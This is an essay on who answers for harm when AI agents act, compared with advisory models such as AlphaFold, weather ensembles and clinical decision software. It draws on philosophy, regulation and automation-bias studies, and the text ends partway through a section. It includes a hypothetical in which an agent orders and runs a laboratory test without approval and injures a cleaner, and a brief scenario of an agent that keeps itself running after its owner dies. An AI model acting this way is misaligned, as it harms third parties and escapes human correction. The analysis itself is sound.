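# Accountability for AI agents that act, compared with scientific models that only advise

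## Outputs, actions and what it means to be answerable

Accountability for AI agents is the question of who must answer when a person gives software a goal, the software carries out the work itself, and something goes wrong. The question is easier for older scientific models, which only advise. A model forecasts a storm or scores a scan, and a trained person reads the result, decides what to do, and normally answers for what follows. With an agent, there may be no human decision between the output and the action, or several organisations may each have made part of that decision.

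In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory wants to know whether a new compound is toxic to liver cells. In one version, a model uses the compound's structure to estimate the probability of toxicity at 0.8. A chemist considers how far to trust that estimate for this class of compound, then decides whether to drop the compound, redesign it or test it. In the other version, the chemist gives an agent an instruction and goes home. The agent receives the same estimate, chooses a laboratory test to confirm it, orders the reagents and starts the test overnight on a robotic bench. Two of the reagents react, and the vapour injures a cleaner.

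The toxicity predictor is an output-only model, which returns a prediction, a design or a text and changes nothing until a person acts on it. The system that ordered the reagents is an AI agent, which plans over several steps and uses tools to change digital or physical things with limited human approval. The chemist is the practitioner, a term that here covers any scientist, clinician, forecaster or engineer who uses a model's output in professional work.

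Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes much the same distinction in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026. It says generative AI "tends to only produce outputs that a human then acts upon", while an agent can make the change itself. IMDA acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent, and it identifies three features that matter for liability: how far the system runs without a human between instruction and outcome, whether it breaks a goal into steps and chooses among them, and whether it can act through tools such as database updates or code execution. The range of tools largely determines how much damage a malfunction can do.

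### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the cleaner's injury could be asking four different things.

Something is causally responsible for the injury if it helped bring it about, so even a cracked hose can be causally responsible. A person is morally responsible if it is fair to blame or praise them, as with a chemist who knew that the two reagents react and let the order stand. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For example, the head of the laboratory owes the safety committee an explanation even if she was abroad that week. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, as when the university has to pay the cleaner's medical bills. From here on, "responsibility" without an adjective means moral responsibility, which a person has when others can rightly attribute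 an outcome to them and so blame them, credit them or expect them to repair it.

The definition of accountability follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies this scheme to machine learning, points out that a society may make people accountable because they can afford to pay, can give explanations or hold a certain place in a hierarchy. Blameworthy people are almost always accountable, but an accountable person need not be blameworthy. A university can therefore name an accountable person before the agent runs, but naming her does not make her blameworthy.

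According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control or freedom in doing what she did (the control condition), and she must have been in a position to understand what she was doing and what might result (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition).

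In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch. But most philosophers don't excuse him if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Many writers also require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, not that John foresaw it.

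They disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have thought an event of just this kind might happen, others that a general belief that someone might get hurt is enough. This matters a good deal for agents, because a chemist may know that agents sometimes take odd steps and have no idea that this one would order these two reagents. She has an excuse under the first view but may not under the second.

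Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, split control into a causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to avoid making one. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually obtained and was sufficient for the outcome, even if the harm would have happened anyway by another route. To meet the avoidance condition, the person must have been able to do something that made her own contribution less likely, but she need not have fully controlled events. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life does not meet this condition. The chemist probably does, because he could have asked the agent to stop before each purchase.

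### Nobody, or everybody a little

Responsibility can go wrong in two different ways when several parties are involved. In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame, though it seems that somebody should. In diffusion of responsibility, several people meet those conditions, but the responsibility spreads so widely that each bears, or feels, little of it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible extreme case of a responsibility gap. An agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm for which no responsible person can be found. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps would grow even when owners are alive, because people have less and less control over complex machines.

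A responsibility gap can arise without a computer. Braham and van Hees, who call it a void, describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither friend is responsible for the missed meeting, since neither had a choice that made it less likely.

Fragmentation, as they call it, is closely related to diffusion. Their example is a hiring committee with a three-way tie among Ben, Alice and Charlie, which the chairman breaks in Ben's favour. Ben and Alice work on the theory of voting and collective choice, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a collective-choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man, but not for hiring a collective-choice theorist. Each of the three is therefore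 responsible for a different set of features of the result, and only the chairman is responsible for all of them.

Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, if no single person can force every outcome, the procedure can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. The proof assumes that everybody involved is autonomous, has the relevant knowledge and has only reasonable options, conditions that a real laboratory is unlikely to meet in full. Still, it suggests why responsibility looks so clear when a model only produces outputs. A chemist who alone decides what to do with a prediction is, in the theorem's terms, a dictator, so responsibility stays with her. Once a supplier's software, a vendor's defaults and a colleague's permissions also shape the outcome, an institution that wants no voids should expect to divide responsibility.

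### Bystanders and many hands

The idea of diffusion has two roots, one in psychology and one in the study of government.

The psychological work began after newspapers reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had helped. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation. They put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom and played a recording of a supposed participant who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Each student believed either that she alone could hear the seizure or that one or four others could hear it too. The intercom let only one person speak at a time, so she could not tell what anyone else was doing.

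| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students | Responded before the victim's voice cut off | Response time | Chance that at least one bystander responds by then (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for hypothetical groups, 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *P* is one bystander's chance of responding and *n* is the number of bystanders. The formula assumes that they decide independently. On these figures, the larger group is about as likely as the lone witness to produce a helper eventually, but the help comes later. At 45 seconds into the fit, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having helped, and a group of five had none. For a person having a seizure, or a laboratory whose agent is working through a list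 of steps, the delay alone can cause all of the harm.

Darley and Latané offered three reasons why bystanders hold back: the duty to help spreads over everyone present, so does the blame for not helping, and each person can suppose that somebody else has already acted. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that it had made no difference, which the response rates contradict. If people cannot notice the effect in themselves, asking team members whether they feel responsible for an agent is a poor check.

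The experiment is a limited guide to workplaces. The groups were small (85% of 13 students is 11 people), the students were strangers, and none of them had the job of dealing with seizures. Staff who supervise software usually have assigned roles, at least on paper. The closest parallel is an alert sent to a whole team without being assigned to anyone.

The other root concerns responsibility itself, regardless of what anyone feels. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two common solutions, assigning all responsibility to the person at the top and assigning it all to the group, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each official caused and willed, and to examine their excuses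 one by one.

Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem over to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* recounts, she saw that after a computer failure the "salient and immediate causal antecedents do not converge with its locus of decision making". The thing that visibly did the damage is in one place and the choices that led to it are somewhere else. She found many hands at four levels:

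- a company in which no single person takes all the development decisions
- separate teams, and outside suppliers, who write different modules
- programs that depend on other programs
- hardware that may share the fault with the code

Machine learning complicates this further because builders now start from models that other firms have trained, each of which is already the work of many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* nevertheless treats tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

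The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the contributing factors as software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these alone might not have killed anybody, and investigators found it hard to blame a single person. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, so this is a case of diffused responsibility, and calling it a responsibility gap would excuse them all.

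### The parties behind an agent

An agent involves more parties than a radiation machine did in the 1980s. IMDA sorts these parties into seven groups, and the table applies those groups to the laboratory.

| Party | In the laboratory case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model inside the agent | Training data, model design, safety tests, built-in limits |
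| Tooling provider | The firm behind the ordering interface that the agent calls | The tool's code and security, and who may call it |
| Platform provider | The service on which the vendor built the agent | Terms of use, and which models and applications it hosts |
| System provider | The vendor that built and sold the agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval |
| Deployer | The university | What the agent may read, write or delete, and who oversees it |
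| End user | The chemist | The goal, the limits in the instruction, approvals on the way |
| Third party | The cleaner | Usually nothing |

One organisation can appear in several rows, for example when a model developer sells a finished agent directly to the public. A longer list in IMDA's annex adds the firms that supply software for routing work among models and tools, and the people who configure and run it day to day. Three roles are enough for most purposes: the developer builds the model or system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the user gives it a task.

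The model developer has the most influence over how the agent behaves in general, but is the least likely to know that it will be used near a shelf of reagents. The university and the chemist know about the reagents but can do little to change the model. Because blame requires both control and knowledge, each party can claim, with some justification, that it did not have enough of one of them.

### From advice to action

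Advice and action in the laboratory case are the two ends of a scale. A system may return the 0.8 and stop. It may recommend a particular test, or draft the order for reagents without sending it. It may send the order once the chemist has clicked to approve it. At the far end, it orders the reagents, runs the test and reports in the morning.

IMDA considers a system's autonomy to depend partly on whether people approve its intermediate steps or only the result. Approving only the result is a real check on a written summary, because the reader can still discard the text. But a chemical run has already happened by the time anyone can approve its result.

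One agent can also sit at several points on the scale, depending on the action. The university might let it search the literature freely, require a confirming click before it spends money, and bar it from the gas valves. The deployer chooses these settings, usually well before the chemist types anything.

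## Why responsibility stays with the practitioner when a model only advises

Before a prediction can have any effect, a practitioner has to choose the question, read the output and its confidence score, check it against other evidence, decide, act, and sign for the result. Some of these steps let her stop, which matters for the control condition, and others let her find out that the prediction is wrong, which matters for the knowledge condition. As long as she can really do both, others can rightly blame her for a careless decision and credit her for a good one.

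### One protein structure, from question to signature

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it can bind to. AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Suppose a biochemist at a drug company studies two human proteins that cause disease when they bind to each other. She wants a compound that keeps them apart, so she needs to know where they touch. If she accepts AlphaFold 3's prediction of the contact site, a team of chemists will spend six months on compounds that fit it.

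Choosing what to ask a model requires knowledge that the model cannot supply. Some proteins have no fixed shape until they bind to a partner. *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), gives the example of the protein 4E-BP2. AlphaFold 2 predicts a helix for it with high confidence, but in nature the protein takes that form only when bound, and the bound structure was in the model's training data. A scientist who wants to know what 4E-BP2 looks like on its own has to know some biology to notice that the prediction shows the bound form.

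Engelhardt (2026) says in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* that deciding what is worth computing is one of the tasks a scientist cannot hand to a tool. He wants physics students who direct AI agents to predict the rough answer before the computation runs, so that they have an expectation to test.

AlphaFold gives each residue a pLDDT score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. EMBL-EBI explains that above 90, both the protein's backbone and the side chains that stick out from it are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right, but some side chains are out of place. A score below 50 can mean that the region has no fixed shape, or that the model had too little information to predict it.

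Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues measured how far residues in AlphaFold 2 predictions were from their positions in published crystal structures (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, 2023).

| pLDDT | Median error (Å) | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. For comparison, two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms differed by a median of 0.3 Å. The confidence score is informative, but one residue in ten in the highest band was off by more than the length of a bond. Side chains matter even more to the biochemist because they make much of the protein's contact with other molecules. Among residues with moderate to high confidence, 7% of side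 chains clearly contradicted the experimental data. The rate was the same for residues that the original publications had discussed by name, so the model was no more reliable for the residues that most interested scientists.

The pLDDT also covers only the area around each residue. It can be high throughout a protein even when the domains (compact folded units) are in the wrong positions relative to each other, so EMBL-EBI's *PAE* recommends reading it together with a second score, the predicted aligned error. For the contact between two proteins, scientists commonly use a third score, ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1.

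An ipTM of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance that the contact is right, but it is an estimate of structural similarity. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, compared ipTM with DockQ, a measure of how closely a predicted contact matches the experimental one. They used the three customary DockQ thresholds, for acceptable, medium and high quality. The same selection of predictions had a different success rate at each threshold, so a single score could not be the probability of success at all three. Their remedy is to take predictions for which the true structure is known and fit a curve for each threshold:

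*g*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) = estimated *P*(DockQ ≥ *t* | *s*)

Here *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold. The curve turns the score into a probability. It never falls as the score rises, so it keeps the ranking of the predictions, apart from ties. A curve fitted to one kind of protein works less well on others. When Sagadinov and colleagues applied a curve fitted to general protein complexes to a separate set of 304, it did worse than the raw score at the two lower thresholds. About 30 examples from the new set were enough to fit a better curve, at least on one of their two measures of calibration.

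A company that records which predictions its experiments have confirmed could therefore tell the biochemist how often its predictions with an ipTM of 0.8 have been right. Without such a record, she knows only that a higher score is better. The chemist with the 0.8 probability of toxicity should also find out whether the model's probabilities have matched test results for compounds like his.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the code, provides the software and its output "as is", without warranties, and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate. It limits the output to theoretical modelling and states that the company has not validated it for clinical use. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* has similar wording for the public database of AlphaFold structures, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbids clinical use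 of a related model for DNA.

These terms protect the company and weaken any excuse the biochemist might offer. She can't claim that she had no reason for doubt, just as John couldn't if he ignored the sign above the treadmill button. Because the warning doesn't identify which residues are wrong, she still needs the scores and an experiment.

One suitable experiment is site-directed mutagenesis, which *Transforming the Landscape of Drug Innovation in AI Era* recommends together with measurements of binding strength. The biochemist changes residues at the predicted contact site and measures how strongly the proteins still bind. If these changes weaken binding and changes elsewhere make little difference, the result supports the prediction. She also has to check that the altered protein still folds properly, because misfolding may prevent binding even if the changed residues aren't at the contact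 site.

Using AlphaFold for that last check would be a mistake. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of 6,967 proteins, each with a single altered residue. At the site of the change, the correlation between predicted and observed deformation was about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to about 0.2 for the mutations that deformed the protein most, which are the ones she needs to know about. Confidence scores don't solve this problem. *CONFIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.03 between one such score, pLDDT, and the change in binding strength for mutations that make the protein BTK resistant to the drug fenebrutinib.

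Asking the same model again is also a weak check, because both runs share the model's systematic errors. Engelhardt makes this point about AI agents that write simulations. Terwilliger and colleagues advise scientists to treat AlphaFold predictions as very useful hypotheses and to determine a structure experimentally when its details matter.

Even if the binding tests support the prediction, the biochemist still has to decide how much risk to accept. A 30% chance of being wrong may be tolerable for a six-month chemistry project but far too high for a trial in patients. The tests have given her the relevant knowledge, and she has control because she can order another experiment, delay the project or drop it. She then signs the report that recommends going ahead.

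If the contact site turns out to be wrong despite sensible tests, she owes the company an explanation but probably deserves no blame. If she skipped the tests, a high score from AlphaFold does not excuse her, because she could have found the error and stopped. But if her manager refused to pay for the tests, he should take some of the blame, since he took away her means of finding the error.

### A forecaster on duty

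A weather forecaster goes through the same steps with much less time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Suppose a duty forecaster in a national weather service looks at 50 machine-learning forecasts, each starting from a slightly different estimate of the current weather. In 12 of them, dangerous rain hits a city that afternoon.

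She uses that share, 24%, as her confidence measure. Like ipTM, it is a probability only if past forecasts with the same share came true about that often. She compares it with the physics-based forecast, the radar and the rain gauges upwind. She also knows that models trained to minimise average error tend to smooth out extremes, so the heaviest rain may be heavier than the forecasts suggest. Then she decides whether to issue a warning in the service's name.

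The forecaster cannot run an experiment to find out the afternoon's weather. But she can compare every past forecast with the weather that followed, so she may know her model's typical errors better than the biochemist knows AlphaFold's. If she issues a warning at a probability of 24% and the city stays dry, she has not necessarily made a mistake, because most warnings at that probability will be followed by a dry day. She is to blame if she issues no warning because she did not look at the radar.

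### Relying on models, trusting people

Both practitioners use a tool that cannot be held responsible for its errors. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) argues that scientists should rely on such models and keep trust for people and organisations. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will work, as a scientist does with a thermometer. Trust adds a moral element, which the paper explains by drawing on two philosophers. In Annette Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill towards what you value. In Katherine Hawley's less demanding account, it means believing that someone has a commitment to do something and depending on them to meet it. A passenger can trust a pilot in Hawley's sense even if the pilot has no particular feelings about him.

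A model has no goodwill and cannot take on a commitment, so neither account applies to it. Bruynseels and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI agents. They allow that a scientist may expect an agent to follow her field's accepted procedures because its designers built it to do so, which they call "thick" reliance. Even then, responsibility for a failure belongs to the people who developed, deployed or applied the system, since the system has no free will or moral intentions.

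They think that assigning responsibility unambiguously requires distinguishing trust from reliance. If the biochemist tells her company that she trusted AlphaFold and it let her down, she describes the model as a colleague who failed her. If she says she relied on it, the company would naturally ask whether she had good reason to.

The distinction rules out holding the machine responsible, but it doesn't settle which of the people involved is. This matters little when one biochemist decided what to do with a prediction, but much more when the system is an agent and many parties are involved.

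The biochemist also has to trust Google DeepMind to some extent, because she cannot retrain AlphaFold herself or inspect every choice that went into it. On Hawley's account, she can trust the company only to do what it has committed to do, and the licence disclaims any commitment that the output will suit her purpose. She can reasonably trust the company to have described honestly how it built and tested the model, but not to be right about her two proteins.

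Bruynseels and colleagues add that relying on a foundation model (a model trained on large amounts of data and usable for many tasks) is harder to justify than relying on a thermometer. Nobody can trace and justify every step of the model's computation, and a good record on one kind of question does not guarantee good answers to another. Developers may also withhold information about how they built the model. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, for example, it withheld the code for six months.

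A scientist who searches a protein database can trace a result to a particular record, and from there to the original experiment. A model trained on the same data usually offers no such link between an output and its sources, although some techniques can suggest which records contributed most. If a database entry is wrong, she can ask the laboratory that submitted it what happened, but she may never learn whether a bad prediction came from the data, the training or her own question.

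Engelhardt argues that opacity matters less than validation. Physicists routinely and reasonably use library code they have never read, because years of use by many people have exposed its errors. A simulation that an AI agent has just written has not been tested in this way. He concludes that delegating is safe exactly when the person who delegates can still validate the output.

Whether a practitioner can check a model's output seems a better test of responsibility than whether she understands how the model produced it. A biochemist doesn't need to know how AlphaFold predicted a contact site if she can find out in the laboratory whether the site is real. Many laboratories have tested the program, but a prediction for a pair of proteins that nobody has studied needs its own check. By the same reasoning, a practitioner who cannot check a prediction adds little by signing off on it.

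### Who can be an author

Scientific journals apply the same reasoning to authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Since 2023 it has also barred chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same position that year.

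A language model could arguably meet the requirements to contribute and to write, but not the requirement to be accountable, which in Bovens's sense includes facing consequences. A chatbot can generate an explanation of a false result, but an editor can't penalize it, and it has no reputation or job to lose.

Human authors can still use these tools, but they must usually disclose it. Bruynseels and colleagues, for example, state that they used GPT-4o to review grammar and clarity, that they then reviewed and edited the text themselves, and that they "take full responsibility" for the content. A declaration like this gives the journal someone to question if an error appears. It doesn't prove that anyone checked the work, since a careless author could make the same declaration.

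### The clinician's independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the government regulates the software behind it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The software has to meet four conditions:

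- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends a dose of a blood thinner might show the kidney result it used, the guideline it applied and any missing data. The doctor can then notice if the kidney result is a month old. FDA guidance also recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. A doctor who has to act within seconds has no time to review this information.

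The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected software to offer a set of options and treated a single specific answer as a sign that the software was a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This makes independent review more important, since a doctor who sees one option has less to compare it with.

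Opaque models don't fit this test well, because their developers can disclose the inputs, the training data and the test results but often cannot give the reasons for a particular output. The test also determines only what the regulator requires of the software. A doctor may be liable for a bad decision whether or not the program she used counts as a device.

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation is in much the same position as one who misreads a diagnostic test. But as these tools become accurate and common, a court might also find a doctor negligent for not using one or for ignoring its advice. Iong warns that doctors could then feel pressure to defer to software against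 their own judgement. This pressure would add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It would also weaken the doctor's control, because she is less free to reject advice if doing so could get her sued for malpractice.

Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, propose limits on what counts as advice in intensive care. They sort tasks by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse the decision and how much clinical judgement it takes to use the output safely. A model may draft a discharge summary for a clinician to review. It may also summarise a complex case before a ward round, but its output must be "advisory rather than directive", and the treating clinician decides. They consider models unsuitable for drug dosing and ventilator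 settings outside closely governed research or pilot projects. The framework is based on the consensus of six authors and has not yet been tested in practice.

For the middle group of tasks, they suggest treating the output like information from a reference source or a junior colleague. These comparisons are quite different under the account of reliance and trust above. A junior doctor has professional duties and can answer for a careless suggestion, which a language model cannot do. The reference source is the safer comparison because it makes clear that the practitioner has to check the output.

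American product liability law has long assigned responsibility in a similar way. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who will use its product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. Courts have applied the doctrine to many medical devices too. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), an early case that used the phrase, a drug had damaged a patient's eyesight, and the manufacturer lost because it had not adequately warned doctors. The doctrine therefore shifts responsibility to the doctor only if the manufacturer has given her the knowledge she needs.

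It is unclear how far courts will extend the doctrine to software that advises doctors. A warning that a program is less accurate for children would fit the doctrine well, because a doctor could act on it. She would learn little about a particular patient from a general statement that the program's outputs vary in confidence.

### What the developer still answers for

A practitioner is not responsible for faults she could not reasonably have discovered. Suppose a coding error in a structure-prediction program adds 40 points to every confidence score. A biochemist sees 95 where she should have seen 55, so she orders fewer tests and the project fails. She controlled the decision, but she lacked some of the knowledge she needed because of the developer's error. Iong similarly argues that a doctor who did not know of a flaw in a system's training data might fairly blame the manufacturer.

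Iong also discusses proposals to make AI developers liable for defective algorithms, including those with coding errors or inadequate data. A defect is harder to define when software keeps learning after it is sold, because the developer can argue that the harmful behaviour came from later data rather than the original design.

Developers are also accountable for what they claim and what they leave out. If a company advertises 98% accuracy for a fracture detector when its own tests found 80%, a doctor who relied on the advertised figure has a much better excuse, and the company may face claims for deception. If the company knew the detector often missed fractures in small children and did not say so, it cannot invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, because it never warned the doctor.

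A disclaimer does not remove all of this liability. Google DeepMind qualifies its disclaimer with "unless required by applicable law", and an agreement between a company and a hospital generally does not bind a patient who never accepted it. The developer's fault also does not automatically clear the practitioner. If the detector missed a child's fracture that was plainly visible on the X-ray, a court could hold the company liable for the missing warning and also find the doctor negligent for not looking at the image.

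## When advice weakens the practitioner's responsibility

A doctor may miss an obvious fracture after looking at the X-ray and agreeing with software that found nothing. She may have had only ninety seconds to look, or her department may question everyone who disagrees with the software. She remains responsible only if she can check the software's output and is free to reject it. Workplaces often limit her ability to check or her freedom to disagree.

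### Agreeing with a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, a mammogram-reading experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

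| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and readers may respond differently to rarer errors. The figures also compare how readers did after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the readers would have done alone.

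*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below its baseline, and some of them presumably could have reached the right answer without it. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this must refer to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Junior professionals and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice.

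Advice from a language model may be more persuasive than a rating alone because it is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, also reports a sign of overreliance. Its assistant made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient and had not yet settled on a view.

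The evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which only some doctors had help from a chatbot. The researchers tried to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart statistically and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It doesn't show what the doctors would do with a wrong suggestion, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

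Doctors can also rely on a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. To protect her patients, a doctor therefore has to work out when the model is wrong, rather than just distrust it.

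Automation bias leaves the control condition intact, since the radiologists could still enter their own ratings, but it affects the knowledge condition. Whether a radiologist should have known better than to follow a wrong suggestion usually depends on what a competent colleague would have noticed. In this experiment, most competent colleagues made the same mistake, even with the image on the screen. A hospital that knows about the study can foresee the error, perhaps more easily than a radiologist who doesn't notice the tool's influence on her. If the hospital installs the tool and does nothing about the risk, it should share the blame.

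### Advice that nobody can check

*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one National Health Service trust in England. A biomedical scientist described software that flagged odd red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia but gave no reason. Staff had to investigate by hand and were unsure how far to trust the software.

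The software was opaque, but the laboratory still had the blood sample and could do its own check, so it remained responsible for what it reported. A harder case would be a program that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. If the doctor treats the patient and no sepsis appears, she can't tell whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false.

A practitioner can learn how often the program has been right about similar patients, but she may have no way to check its prediction for this one. If she can't check it, she doesn't meet the knowledge condition for responsibility in that case. She is still free to ignore the program, but that freedom is of little use if she has no better basis for deciding. It is fair to hold her responsible for using the program on a kind of patient nobody had tested it on, and to hold those who validated and bought it responsible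 for its general reliability.

Some errors form a pattern that only an institution can see, because a single patient's result would rarely reveal it. Another scientist told Nouis and colleagues that an AI tool under-read certain cell abnormalities in minority populations, so staff had to double-check everything.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that having software explain its recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong ones. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, which is when they most need to check it. An explanation is useful if it leads the doctor to something she can verify, such as the date of a kidney test, but a fluent account of why the program is right may only make her more confident.

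### Too many cases, too little time

Suppose a radiologist has three hours to report on 60 scans, and a careful reading takes six minutes. She has time to check any given scan properly, but no more than 30 of them. If software marks most of the scans as normal, she can finish the list, but only by accepting most of its results after a glance.

The practitioner no longer meets the control condition, because she has no reasonable opportunity to examine every scan on her list. As a result, she also lacks the knowledge that a proper reading would have given her. She is still responsible for choosing sensibly which scans to read carefully, and for telling someone that the list is too long. The manager who set the list can also work out that it is too long, and has the power to change it.

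There is less direct evidence on time pressure than on wrong advice. The physicians in the 2024 trial had an hour for up to six cases and averaged about nine minutes on each, so their results may not apply to a doctor with a full waiting room. Participants in Nouis and colleagues' study praised AI for speeding up diagnosis. If a hospital uses the saved minutes to book more patients, doctors lose the time they need to check the AI's advice.

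### When the employer prefers the model

An administrator interviewed by Nouis and colleagues said that the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it. If errors recur, the trust investigates both the algorithm and the staff. The log could protect a doctor who had good reason to disagree with the software. But a manager could also use it to pressure staff to follow the software, for example by ranking them on how often they override it. The researchers report no penalties for overriding.

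In a hypothetical hospital, a bad outcome counts against a nurse if she overrode the model's advice, but not if she followed it. Following the model is then always safer for her career. She may know that a recommendation is wrong, in which case she meets the knowledge condition for responsibility but not the control condition.

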